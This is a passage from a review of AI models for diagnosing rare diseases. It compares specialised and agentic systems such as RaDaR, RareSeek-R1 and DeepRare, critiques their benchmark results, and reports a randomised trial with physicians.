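RareDxR1 led DeepSeek-R1 by 18 points on well-represented diseases but by only 2.4 on those with few cases. One would expect this difference from the overshadowing experiments. On diseases with few cases, the lead grew to 10.8 points when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the first ten answers counted, so the training often brought the right disease onto the list without putting it first.

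Jiang, Wu and colleagues regard the result for diseases with no training cases as proof that the model learned a general method of diagnosis. But the difference was only 15 correct first answers against 10, and the question-and-answer pairs used to train the model may also have covered these diseases.

In TrustMed-RL, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 16.3% to 24.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 37.1%. The reward for a diagnosis depended on the evidence behind it:

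*R* = *d* (0.10 + 0.90 √*c*)

where *d* is the credit for correctness, from 0 to 1, and *c* is the share of the available specialist reports on images that the model obtained. A fully correct diagnosis earned 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1 with all of them. Training therefore discouraged lucky guesses. When Zhan and colleagues counted only diagnoses backed by at least half of the available test findings, TrustMed-RL's accuracy fell to 32.5%, ahead of GPT-4o's 25.7% but still behind GPT-5's 43.2%.

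Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at detecting faulty images, although the rewards covered that task too. The model detected 73% of images that showed the wrong part of the body after fine-tuning, but 53% after reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the training put too little weight on telling one kind of fault from another.

In both studies, the weaker base model gained more. RareDxR1's training added 26.5 points to the DeepSeek version and 22.8 to the stronger Qwen3 version. On the cases that Zhan and colleagues classed as solvable, fine-tuning added 12.3 points to a 2-billion-parameter model and 9.5 to an 8-billion-parameter model. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and none is close to a frontier model, but the results give some reason to expect smaller gains from training a frontier model in the same way.

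### What synthetic cases add

To test whether synthetic patient cases are useful, Chen and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. Adding synthetic cases to real ones helped most where real cases were scarcest. Accuracy rose by 7.31 points for diseases with no real training case and by 7.32 points for diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in a million. Real cases covered only 3.5% of the diseases in the latter group, and adding synthetic cases raised coverage to 32.8%.

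Training on synthetic data alone gave slightly higher accuracy than training on real data alone (39.08% against 37.58%), even though the test cases came from real case reports. This does not show that a synthetic case is as useful for training as a real one, because the full synthetic collection is about twice the size of the real one and spreads its cases evenly across diseases. The test set also has at most three cases per disease, so a model can score well by knowing a little about many diseases. If the test included diseases in proportion to how often patients have them, training on real cases would probably work better, because those cases are concentrated on the more common diseases.

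Orphanet lists no findings for some diseases, so the researchers could not make synthetic cases of them. The model trained only on synthetic cases improved on these diseases too. It must have learned something that applies across diseases, such as how to compare candidate diagnoses or a tendency to consider rare ones.

The researchers also varied the number of synthetic cases per disease from 1 to 30. Accuracy followed a power law, which means that it was proportional to the number of cases raised to a fixed exponent, here 0.082. Thirty times as much data therefore multiplies accuracy by

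30^0.082 ≈ 1.32

A model that scored 30% with one case per disease would reach about 40% with 30 cases. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by only 1.06, and doubling the accuracy would take about 4,700 times as much data.

On hospital records the exponent was lower, at 0.056, so a thirtyfold increase multiplied accuracy by about 1.21. That estimate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.100, which corresponds to a relative gain of 5% to 41%.

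Chen and colleagues see the trend as a predictable way to improve such models. However, it has held only up to 30 cases per disease, and it will probably flatten because every synthetic case for a disease draws on the same Orphanet profile. Additional cases will eventually do little more than recombine findings the model has already learned.

### Scores against other models

RareSeek-R1 led every frontier model in the study by at least 19 points on records from its training hospitals, but the 283 records from other hospitals are a fairer test. It ranked the right disease first in 71.9% of those, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5. On RareBench, its lead was only 39.2% to 35.3%, and Yang and colleagues report overlapping margins of error for the two scores. RareSeek-R1 and Exomiser were nearly level on RareBench, at 57.7% and 57.5%, when the right disease could appear anywhere in the first ten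 answers.

The 14-point lead on hospital records probably overstates what RareSeek-R1 would achieve elsewhere. The 283 records cover just 21 diseases and come from the same Tianjin data platform as some of the training records, though from different hospitals. If RareSeek-R1 learned from its training which rare diseases turn up in Chinese hospitals, it had a much shorter list to choose from than GPT-5, which did not have that information.

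Yang and colleagues also tested RareSeek-R1 on a wider range of diseases, using 147 patients from the Guangzhou hospital with 109 different diseases. Given the full written record but no genetic data, the model was right in 31.2% of cases, less than half its score on the 75 diseases in the main set of records. The wider range may not be the only reason for the lower score, because these patients had all had their exomes sequenced and so may have been harder to diagnose.

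For these patients, the knowledge graph helped little when the model had only the written record, raising accuracy to 33.2%. When the model also received a short list of suspicious variants, the graph raised accuracy from 57.5% to 77.0%. On the Phenopacket Store, with only HPO terms, it nearly doubled accuracy, from 21.0% to 41.4%. Without the graph, the trained model did worse than Exomiser, which scored 27.0%. The graph probably shares sources with the test patients, as the phenotype rankers' profiles do, so part of this gain may come from looking up the answer. Even so, retrieval still added a good deal after 500 million tokens of training.

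RaDaR does best on RareArena cases at an early stage, before the decisive tests have been done. These scores are for the first five answers, so they are not comparable with RareSeek-R1's.

| Test set | RaDaR (32B) | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareArena, early stage | 42.53% | 38.40% | 35.52% |
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital, 211 patients | 66.92% | 62.13% | 61.80% |

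On the early-stage cases, RaDaR led the second-best model by 1.07 points for diseases that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000 and by 6.90 points for those that affect about 1 in a million. Synthetic cases would produce this pattern, because they add most where real cases are missing. Once the decisive test results were available, RaDaR still had the highest overall score, at 70.34%, but it no longer led in every prevalence group. Specialised training seems to matter most when the disease is very rare and little evidence is available.

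The hospital result is better evidence than RareArena because the records were never public and cover 152 diseases. But RaDaR's lead of 4.8 points among 211 patients amounts to about ten more correct diagnoses. RaDaR also did best at the three other hospitals, which each contributed 27 to 61 patients. It came second on RareBench, scoring 53.93% to gpt-oss-120b's 55.02%, so a strong general-purpose model could match it when the input was a list of findings.

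Every language model that Chen and colleagues compare with RaDaR is open. They left out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, arguing that privacy rules prevent hospitals from using closed models. That is a reason not to deploy a closed model, but it would not have prevented them from testing one on RareArena, whose cases are already public. The results therefore show that RaDaR is a very good open model, but not how it compares with closed ones.

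TrustMed-RL offers a partial answer, because its developers used RareArena cases and included closed models in their comparison. GPT-5 beat their trained model by 17 points when both could use the same simulated tests and searches. RaDaR has four times as many parameters as TrustMed-RL and a different task, so it might come closer to GPT-5. Training on rare diseases can clearly make a small model outperform larger open ones. But only RareSeek-R1 beats GPT-5 by a wide margin, on records from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on the 21 diseases from Tianjin. OpenAI has since released several newer models.

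### Running a model inside the hospital

A rare-disease model could be worth having even if a frontier model is more accurate. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patients' records stay in the hospital. This is especially important for rare diseases, because a detailed account of an unusual illness can identify a patient even without a name. The hospital also decides when to change the model, whereas a company can update or withdraw a commercial service.

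The model's size determines whether this is practical. At the usual two bytes per parameter, RaDaR's 32 billion parameters need 64 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one or two specialised processors. RareSeek-R1 needs 140 gigabytes, and the full DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1,340. Compression can reduce all three figures, but the ratios between them stay the same.

Chen and colleagues found that DeepRare, the agentic system, took five to ten minutes per case, too long for them to run it on RareArena's 12,938 test cases. A hospital screening every new admission would have the same problem, although a doctor with one puzzling patient could easily wait ten minutes.

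These are arguments for a small, open model, whether or not it is specialised. A hospital could install gpt-oss-120b or a Qwen model and keep its records just as private. Rare-disease training offers more accuracy for a given amount of hardware. RareDxR1's 14-billion-parameter models beat the full DeepSeek-R1 on both RareArena and the Boston notes, with about a fiftieth of the parameters. For a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company and can't afford a large machine, this is probably the best argument for specialised training.

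Chen and colleagues have released RaDaR's weights, training data and code, so another team could repeat the training on a newer base model. Other teams cannot fully repeat RareSeek-R1's training, because its data include confidential hospital records. Synthetic cases avoid this problem because they do not describe real patients.

### Diseases without training cases

Even with synthetic cases, RaDaR's training data cover 5,877 diseases and omit nearly 2,000 others. The omitted diseases are mostly ultra-rare ones for which the databases list no findings to build a case from. About two thirds of the diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in a million have no training case, real or synthetic.

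None of this training teaches a model when not to diagnose a rare disease. RaDaR's training cases all end in a rare diagnosis, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RareSeek-R1 has no explicit way to exclude common diseases. Either model could therefore diagnose rare diseases in patients who have common ones. RareDxR1's results on DiagnosisArena, which its developers used as a test of common diseases, provide some reassurance. The DeepSeek version's score rose from 27.8% before training to 35.7% after, whereas it would have fallen if the model had started to call everything rare. The trained model still scored below the full DeepSeek-R1, which reached 45.6%.

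A trained model also goes out of date. Researchers describe new rare diseases every year, and a model can't learn about them from texts that predate them. RareSeek-R1's case reports stop in October 2024. If a laboratory linked a new gene to Mira's symptoms after that, the model's parameters wouldn't include the link until someone retrained it. Adding an entry to the knowledge graph is much quicker than retraining, though Yang and colleagues note that such databases also lag behind new discoveries.

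Live searches can narrow this gap without training. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 written diagnostic instructions and access to biomedical databases. Its Recall@1 rose from 10.7% to 60.7% for diseases that the researchers could not match to an Orphanet entry, many of which were presumably new or poorly catalogued.

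## Adding retrieval, tools or several models to a general-purpose model

Developers can also leave a general-purpose model as it is and build a system around it that searches for evidence, runs diagnostic programs or compares several models' answers. Such systems have usually diagnosed more rare-disease patients than the same models did alone. The improvement depends on what the system can look up, and simple retrieval has sometimes made results worse.

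### How DeepRare works

DeepRare, the agentic system that Zhao and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the most thoroughly tested example. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, directs the other programs and keeps a record of what they find. Given Mira's hospital record, the system would go through six steps:

1. **Standardise the findings.** A language model picks out her findings, and a second program matches each one to the closest HPO term. It drops any finding without a close match.
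2. **Search for evidence.** The system looks up her findings on the web, in PubMed and in reference sources such as Orphanet and OMIM. It also compares her with a bank of 67,795 past cases and keeps the relevant ones among the 50 most similar.
3. **Run diagnostic tools.** Two phenotype rankers, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, suggest five diseases each, and a language model adds five from its own knowledge.
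4. **Draft a list.** The central model combines all this into five candidates. If Mira's exome is available, Exomiser ranks her variants and the model revises the list.
5. **Check each candidate.** The system looks up each disease by name, and the model judges whether it fits her.
6. **Repeat or report.** If the model rejects every candidate, the system widens its search and starts again. Otherwise it gives a ranked list, with reasons and links to sources.

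The fifth step lets the system search by disease name, which Mira's record doesn't contain. Once the system has proposed Leber congenital amaurosis, it can fetch the Orphanet page on that disease and compare it with her findings. But this works only if the system proposed the right disease in an earlier step.

The first step, listing the patient's HPO terms, is also easy to get wrong. When Zhao and colleagues simply asked DeepSeek-V3 to do it, physicians judged the result incorrect for 58.4% of records, compared with 13.1% for DeepRare's two-stage method.

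### DeepRare's scores

DeepRare averaged 57.18% Recall@1 across seven public test sets. The next-best system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, averaged 33.39%. These averages give a test set of 40 cases the same weight as one of 2,283. If every case counts equally, the scores are about 44% and 28%, so the lead shrinks from 24 points to about 15.

Two features of the test probably favoured DeepRare. DeepRare's instructions required every diagnosis on its list to be a rare disease, while the plain models were asked only for the most likely diagnoses. Because every patient in the test had a rare disease, this requirement ruled out many wrong answers without excluding any correct ones. DeepRare can also search PubMed, where it might find the report that a test case came from. The researchers removed identical cases from the case bank, but DeepRare could still find them online.

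Private hospital records avoid the second problem. On 975 cases from Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, DeepRare scored 58.3%, compared with 42.4% for DeepSeek-V3 alone. However, DeepRare had some local information, because its case bank included 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital. RaDaR's developers measured much lower scores for DeepRare in their own tests.

The researchers also tested DeepRare on patients with exome data from two hospitals.

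| Hospital | Patients | DeepRare, HPO terms only | Exomiser, with exome | DeepRare, with exome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | 168 | 39.9% | 55.9% | 69.1% |
| Hunan Children's | 162 | 33.3% | 58.0% | 63.6% |

DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools, so the last two columns show what the rest of the system adds to Exomiser's ranking. The rest of the system added about 22 correct first answers at Xinhua and nine in Hunan. The exome data helped more, adding about 30 points at each hospital. DeepRare did worse without exome data than Exomiser did with it.

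### What each part of DeepRare adds

Zhao and colleagues tried five general-purpose models in the central role. With GPT-4o, average Recall@1 rose from 26.11% for the model alone to 54.67% for the whole system. With DeepSeek-V3, it rose from 26.99% to 56.94%. (The paper's full results table gives averages that differ from these by less than a point.)

The choice of model mattered little on average, with scores ranging from 50.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57.2% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 when each worked alone, but slightly worse in the central role. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the result doesn't show how much a current frontier model would gain.

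The next table separates the effect of similar past cases from that of the other parts. Zhao and colleagues report that adding either web knowledge or self-checking to GPT-4o improved its performance, but their detailed results combine these two with the diagnostic tools. The first four columns cover the public collections in RareBench, tested with GPT-4o. The last covers Xinhua patients whose diseases do not appear in the case bank, tested with DeepSeek-V3.

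| Recall@1 | RAMEDIS (624 cases) | MME (40) | LIRICAL (370) | HMS (88) | Xinhua, unseen diseases (153) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 35.5% | 2.5% | 31.1% | 47.7% | 26.1% |
| With similar cases | 70.0% | 62.5% | 41.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% |
| With web knowledge, tools and self-checking | 36.9% | 42.5% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 30.7% |
| Full DeepRare | 73.2% | 72.5% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 37.3% |

On RAMEDIS, RareBench's large collection of metabolic disease cases, giving GPT-4o similar cases from a case bank doubled its accuracy. The other additions together raised accuracy by 1.4 points without the similar cases and by 3.2 points with them. The case bank holds many typical patients with the same diseases, so the model often only had to recognise a match. On HMS, a set of outpatients from a German clinic, similar cases alone did not improve accuracy.

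The last column is the best guide to how DeepRare would handle a disease when it has no past patient with that disease to draw on. The full system gained 11 points there, or 17 more correct diagnoses among 153 patients. Similar cases still helped a little, because patients with related diseases gave the model useful leads. For the rarest diseases, which are least likely to appear in any case bank, a gain of this size is more realistic than the 30-point average.

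### DeepRare's failures and the crowding-out argument

Three specialists reviewed 200 randomly chosen cases in which the right disease was not among DeepRare's first five answers.

| Main reason for the failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Gave findings the wrong weight | 41% |
| Named a look-alike disease | 38.5% |
| Named a different disease with a related cause | 15.5% |
| Made a factual error in its reasoning | 2.5% |
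| Linked evidence wrongly | 2.5% |

The crowding-out argument blames either missing or displaced knowledge, and these results bear on both. DeepRare looks up missing knowledge, and it rarely failed because of a factual error. Its most common failure looks more like displaced knowledge. For example, it sometimes gave too much weight to a positive antinuclear antibody test, which is not specific to any one disease, and too little to a very low alkaline phosphatase level, which is much more informative. This is like ignoring one of the three findings that favour the rare disease in the Bayesian example.

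However, DeepRare's instructions exclude common diseases from its final list, so only another rare disease could have displaced the right answer there. A model might also misjudge a finding because it never learned how specific that finding is, which would still be a lack of knowledge.

The failures on look-alike diseases probably have little to do with either version. For instance, DeepRare often confused *CTCF*-related disorder with Cornelia de Lange syndrome because HPO terms alone did not distinguish them. More training is unlikely to help if the input doesn't contain the answer, but a genetic test could help.

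### When retrieval helps and when it harms

Zhao and colleagues also tested a simpler system that gave DeepSeek-V3 retrieved material without the rest of DeepRare.

| Test set | Cases | DeepSeek-V3 alone | With plain retrieval | In DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 40 | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| MyGene2 | 146 | 20.8% | 30.1% | 72.6% |
| DDD | 2,283 | 34.0% | 39.4% | 43.0% |
| MIMIC-IV-Rare | 1,875 | 14.6% | 12.8% | 29.2% |
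| LIRICAL | 370 | 33.2% | 29.5% | 56.0% |
| HMS | 88 | 42.1% | 36.4% | 57.0% |
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 40.1% | 28.6% | 72.6% |

Plain retrieval raised average accuracy across the seven sets from 27.1% to 31.3%, but lowered accuracy on four of them. Most of the gain came from the 40 cases in MME. If every case counts equally, plain retrieval added only half a percentage point.

A simple calculation shows how retrieval can do harm. Suppose a model diagnoses 40% of patients correctly on its own. With retrieval, it picks the right disease 70% of the time if that disease is among the retrieved candidates, but only 10% of the time if it isn't, because the other candidates mislead it. If the search finds the right disease for 60% of patients, accuracy is

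0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%

If the search finds it for only 40%, accuracy falls to 34%, lower than without retrieval. A better search finds it more often, and checking candidates afterwards can reduce the loss of accuracy when the search fails. DeepRare does both, which may be why it improved on DeepSeek-V3 in all seven sets.

Adding copies of a model does not make up for a lack of new information. Zhao and colleagues tested MDAgents, in which several copies of the same model take on different medical roles and discuss the case. Compared with using the model alone, MDAgents lowered average accuracy from 26.2% to 20.1% with GPT-4o and from 27.1% to 18.8% with DeepSeek-V3.

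### Supplying rare candidates

If a model contains knowledge of rare diseases but lists common ones instead, prompting it separately for rare candidates should help. Schumacher and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and compared it with their own system, RareScale, which gets its candidates from a small trained model. In both versions, GPT-4o could reject all the candidates.

"Rare" here means one of 575 diseases in an expert system, a program built on rules written by medical experts, with no prevalence cut-off. The system generated symptoms for each imaginary patient, and a language model turned them into a conversation with a doctor. The researchers left out diseases that the system could not identify from symptoms alone, such as Friedreich's ataxia. The table gives GPT-4o's results on 3,403 of these conversations.

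| Source of rare candidates | Right disease first | In the first five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o itself | 26.0% | 52.7% |
| Small trained model | 33.1% | 74.4% |

Giving GPT-4o its own candidate diagnoses made its answers slightly worse. This counts against the simplest version of displacement, in which the model can already produce the right disease and needs only a prompt to do so. The trained model's candidates helped a good deal, mainly by getting the right disease onto the list. GPT-4o seldom ranked that disease first, which may be appropriate when it has only symptoms to work from.

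But the same expert system produced both the training and test conversations, so the small model had learned the rules behind the test. Its candidates might help less with real patients, whose symptoms don't follow those rules. All the test patients also had rare diseases, so the study can't show how often the extra candidates would mislead a doctor about a patient with an ordinary illness.

### Reconciling several models' answers

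*RareLens*, from July 2026, describes a system that relies on different models making different mistakes. Eleven general-purpose models, from GPT-5 down to small open ones, each name five diseases and give a confidence for each. The system merges duplicate names, which leaves an average of 26.7 candidates per patient. A separate program then ranks the candidates using signals such as how many models proposed a disease, how high they ranked it and the confidence they gave.

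The developers trained this ranking program on about 34,000 rare-disease cases with known diagnoses. It is the only part of the diagnostic system trained for the task, and it learns mainly how to weigh the models' answers, not medical facts. A case counted as rare if its diagnosis matched an entry in Orphanet or, if there was no match, if GPT-5 classed the diagnosis as rare.

On 8,567 test cases, RareLens ranked the right disease first in 65.5% at the first visit, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5, the best single model. At follow-up the scores were 88.4% and 81.0%. Follow-up information can include biopsy and genetic results, which may be almost enough on their own to identify the disease.

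RareLens also beat simple ways of combining the answers, such as taking a majority vote. It ranked the right disease first in 15.3% of the first-visit cases that at least ten models got wrong. This is possible because a model can list the right disease third or fourth, or one model may be right when the others are wrong. The ranking program can't help when no model names the disease.

The right disease was often among the eleven models' answers but ranked too low. Better ranking recovered some of those cases without adding to any model's knowledge. However, most of the rare-disease cases probably come from published reports, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

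### Screening and false alarms

A doctor has to suspect a rare disease before anyone can diagnose it. *RareLens* is unusual in testing this step on patients with and without rare diseases. Ten models estimate each patient's risk from the information available at a first visit, and a learned formula merges their estimates. The developers then fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to reproduce the merged score by itself. This fine-tuned model is specialised for rare diseases, and a hospital can run it on its own computers.

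The trained model was tested on 31,505 patients, about 27% of whom had a rare disease. It gave a randomly chosen rare-disease patient a higher score than a randomly chosen other patient 91.7% of the time. GPT-5 did so 90.5% of the time, so the training gained little over a strong general-purpose model.

At the threshold the developers chose, the screening model detected 77.8% of patients with rare diseases and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the others. About 82% of the patients it flagged had a rare disease, but that share depends on how common rare diseases were among the patients screened. The table applies the same error rates to 10,000 patients.

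| Patients with a rare disease | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged patients with a rare disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27%, as in the test | 2,101 | 475 | 82% |
| 5% | 389 | 618 | 39% |
| 1% | 78 | 644 | 11% |

The 5% row is close to the share of the population with a rare disease. Many of those people already have a diagnosis, so the share of a family doctor's patients with an undiagnosed rare disease may be closer to the last row. False alarms at that rate could be acceptable if the next step is a careful second look, but not if it is an expensive genetic test.

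The test may also have been easier than real screening. Most of the rare cases came from published reports, while many of the others came from hospital records. The developers put all the cases into the same format, but a model could still detect differences between how doctors write for journals and for hospital files.

Zhao and colleagues also added a simple screening step to DeepRare, using a small classifier trained on about 115,000 descriptions of patients' findings. They compared the classifier with DeepSeek-V3 on 1,227 patients with rare diseases and 4,825 people who had common diseases or were healthy. DeepSeek-V3 detected 91% of the rare cases but wrongly classified about 63% of the other people as having a rare disease. The classifier detected 86% of the rare cases and misclassified about 4% of the others.

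DeepSeek-V3's error here is the opposite of crowding out, probably in part because the question told the model it was a specialist in rare diseases. Still, the result shows how easily a prompt can push a general-purpose model from overlooking rare diseases to flagging them in most people.

### Leaving the probabilities to a separate program

In a more radical design, the language model does not make the diagnosis. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to question the patient and turn the answers into standard findings. A separate program starts from each disease's prevalence and uses Bayes' theorem to update the disease's probability after every answer. It gives less weight to an answer if the patient sounds unsure.

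The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. Suppose two diseases are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. Asking about a symptom that occurs in 90% of patients with the first disease and 10% of patients with the second would leave 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53. Asking about a symptom equally common in both would gain nothing. The program gives a diagnosis once one disease passes a chosen probability, and gives no diagnosis if none does within a fixed number of questions.

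The main test used 50 simulated patients from DDXPlus, a collection covering 49 diseases. "Rare" means the 16 least prevalent, a much looser definition than 1 person in 2,000. MoBayes ran with GPT-5.4-nano, a small, cheap model.

| Diseases | Patients | GPT-5.4 alone, right diagnosis first | MoBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 55% | 90% |
| Medium | 17 | 71% | 71% |
| Rare | 13 | 54% | 69% |

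In these figures, GPT-5.4 did about as well on rare diseases as on common ones. MoBayes improved most on the common ones, and its gain on rare diseases amounts to two patients. The figures therefore don't support Kesmen and colleagues' claim that GPT-5.4 degrades sharply on rare diseases, which they attribute to how often diseases appear in its training text. MoBayes also had disease statistics from about a million simulated patients in the same collection.

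A second experiment, which removed that advantage, is more relevant to displaced knowledge. GPT-5.4 estimated how often each finding occurs in 18 diseases, and the researchers used such estimates both to simulate patients and to supply MoBayes. The score combines the share of patients a system chose to diagnose with its accuracy on those patients. GPT-5.4 alone scored 95 on common diseases and 75 on rare ones, while MoBayes scored 83 and 84. The pattern was similar with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 88 and 79 alone, while MoBayes scored 69 and 82.

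Both models could therefore state facts about the rarer diseases that they used less well when diagnosing patients themselves. We would expect this if the knowledge had been displaced, although the test had only 50 simulated patients per model. MoBayes lost more accuracy on common diseases (12 points with GPT-5.4 and 19 with Gemini) than it gained on rare ones (9 and 3), so it was not more accurate overall. GPT-5.4 alone ranked the right disease first in 72% of cases, compared with 70% for MoBayes.

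The researchers also changed MoBayes's prior directly, making all 49 DDXPlus diseases equally likely at the start. Accuracy on rare diseases rose from 62% to 77%, accuracy on medium ones fell from 76% to 65%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%. The rise and the fall each came from only two patients, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement. It fits the Bayesian argument that a system can recognise more rare diseases by giving up accuracy elsewhere. MoBayes also can't diagnose any disease missing from its table, which is a serious limitation because there are thousands of rare diseases.

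### Better questions without rare-disease tools

A system designed for general diagnosis can also help with rare diseases. *MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) describes a general diagnostic system that questions a simulated patient for up to 20 turns. One part summarises the conversation, another collects opinions from simulated specialists, a third looks up diseases in a general biomedical knowledge graph, and a fourth identifies missing evidence. GPT-4o performs all these tasks except the lookup.

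The researchers compared it with a simpler GPT-4o doctor on 4,421 cases. Their cut-off for a rare disease is close to the European one.

| Prevalence of the disease | Simple GPT-4o doctor | MeDxAgent | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, more than 1 in 100 | 56.3% | 61.1% | 4.8 |
| Uncommon, 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000 | 55.4% | 64.5% | 9.1 |
| Rare, fewer than 1 in 2,000 | 37.1% | 49.0% | 11.9 |

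MeDxAgent's gain was largest for rare diseases, where the simple doctor also made the most errors. It removed about 19% of the simple doctor's errors on rare diseases, 20% on uncommon ones and 11% on common ones. Part of the original gap therefore came from how the model gathered and organised evidence, which a developer can improve without training the model on rare diseases.

The summary was the most useful single addition, raising overall accuracy from 52.8% to 54.9%. Sanghvi and colleagues found that it worked particularly well on rare diseases, and suggest that it helps when the important findings are few and scattered through the conversation. This resembles the length effect in the overshadowing experiments, where irrelevant text made a model more likely to overlook a decisive detail.

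Adding the knowledge graph alone lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 51.7%, because the system gave too much weight to the retrieved diseases and often stopped asking questions too soon. The graph did help the full system, where removing it lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 56.0%. As in DeepRare, retrieved candidates were more useful when other parts of the system could check them.

Timing mattered even more. Accuracy rose from 34.7% to 52.8% when the system waited until the tenth turn, rather than the second, to start asking questions to separate its leading candidates. With little evidence, the early candidates were often wrong, and further questions kept the system focused on them. In Mira's case, a system that settled too early on slow visual development might spend its remaining questions on other developmental milestones and never ask about her eye movements.

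The same design helped newer models less, adding 10.3 points to GPT-4o's overall accuracy but 2.3 to Grok 4.1's and 3.0 to DeepSeek-V3.2's. On case reports from PubMed, both newer models did about five points worse with MeDxAgent than with the simple design.

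## Studies with physicians and patients

A system that scores well on its own may not help a doctor, who can overlook its correct suggestions or accept its wrong ones. Several teams have therefore tested rare-disease systems with physicians. Another team, partly from OpenAI, has used a general-purpose model to re-examine the cases of patients whose genetic tests had not led to a diagnosis.

### RaDaR's randomised trial

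A randomised trial of RaDaR provides the best evidence that a specialised model can help physicians. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues recruited 84 practising physicians from 28 hospitals through social media, and 76 completed the trial. They worked in paediatrics, internal medicine or neurology and had a median of four years' experience.

Each physician diagnosed five patients from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The team cut off each patient's record before the disease name or the result of a decisive test appeared. The physicians first diagnosed the cases from their own knowledge, then tried again, one group with the internet alone and the other with the internet and RaDaR. The internet-only group was told not to use any language model. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group they came from, and accepted closely related diagnoses as correct.

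| | Internet only (40 physicians) | Internet and RaDaR (36 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before any help | 11.50% | 13.33% |
| Correct with help | 28.00% | 49.44% |
| Minutes per case | 3.69 | 3.82 |
| Helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.36 | 4.19 |
| High confidence, among wrong diagnoses | 27.1% | 65.9% |

With RaDaR, physicians correctly diagnosed about one more case in every five and took no more time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy is 11 to 32 percentage points, so there is a clear benefit, though its size is uncertain. The team found no sign that the benefit depended on a physician's specialty or experience.

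The analysis left out the eight physicians who did not finish. If the groups started with 42 physicians each, as planned, six of the eight came from the RaDaR group. Even if all six had got every case wrong, that group's accuracy would have fallen only to about 42%.

The trial compared physicians using RaDaR with physicians using no language model, so it does not show that RaDaR's training on rare diseases caused the benefit. A general-purpose model might have helped just as much. The physicians worked from written records and could not examine the patients, and the trial did not measure whether patients received better care.

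### Confident mistakes

After each case, the physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The RaDaR group gave a rating of 4 or 5 to about 60 of its 91 wrong diagnoses, and the internet-only group to about 39 of its 144. Physicians with RaDaR therefore made fewer mistakes, but they were confidently wrong in a third of their cases, compared with a fifth in the other group. This could harm patients, because a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to order another test or refer the patient.

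Chen and colleagues also calculated a calibration error, the average gap between confidence and correctness. They converted the confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each with 1 for a right diagnosis or 0 for a wrong one. A wrong diagnosis with the highest confidence gives an error of 1, and one with a rating of 2 gives 0.25. The average error was 0.48 with RaDaR and 0.39 without it. A physician who always chose the middle of the scale would score 0.5, only slightly worse than the RaDaR group. The team describes this analysis as exploratory, and it needs repeating in a larger trial.

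In *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026), Aranzazu Viñas of the University of the Basque Country says that AI errors may be especially hard to detect in rare diseases, where the evidence is poorer. Viñas's recent study suggests that doctors continue to trust an AI's judgement after new clinical information shows it is wrong.

### RaDaR over successive visits

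Chen and colleagues also looked back at 113 patients at two Beijing hospitals to see whether RaDaR could have suggested the right disease sooner. None of the patients had a diagnosis when they first came. For each visit, the team gave RaDaR the record up to that point and asked for up to ten possible diseases. They then compared the first visit at which RaDaR listed the right disease with the first visit at which doctors recorded that they suspected it or ordered a test specific to it.

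RaDaR listed the disease before the doctors recorded their suspicion in 61.06% of patients and at the same visit in 25.66%. It missed the disease in the other 13.27%. On average, it listed the disease 1.62 visits, or 1.87 months, before the doctors suspected it. The lead exceeded three months in only 13 patients, and ten months in five of those.

One patient had an overgrowth of fatty tissue on the left side of the body that had lasted 16 years, and genetic blood tests had found nothing. RaDaR suggested *PIK3CA*-related overgrowth spectrum at the first visit, whereas the doctors considered it at the fourth. A biopsy later confirmed the diagnosis. The variant that causes this disease is often present only in the affected tissue, so a blood test can easily miss it.

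The measure is generous to RaDaR, mainly because of the long lists. Doctors usually write down only the few diseases they seriously suspect, and they may think of a disease without recording it. RaDaR could name ten at every visit, and a single appearance of the right one counted, even in tenth place. Suppose each list had a 20% chance of including the right disease. Over four visits, the chance that at least one list included it would be

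1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

if the lists were independent. In practice, lists for the same patient overlap, so repeated attempts help less than this. The reviewers also gave credit when a list strongly implied the disease without naming it. Wrong suggestions cost nothing, although a doctor would have had to consider them. (The paper is inconsistent about whether its main figures count all ten names or only the first five.)

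The same measure is fairer for comparing models, because it is equally generous to all of them. The team gave each model a score based on

1 − *v*/(*n* + 1)

where *v* is the first visit at which the model listed the disease and *n* is the patient's total number of visits. For a patient with four visits, a model that listed the disease at the first would score 0.8, and one that listed it at the fourth would score 0.2. RaDaR averaged 0.47, gpt-oss 0.41 and DeepSeek-R1 0.37. This favours the specialised model, but the study did not include a closed frontier model.

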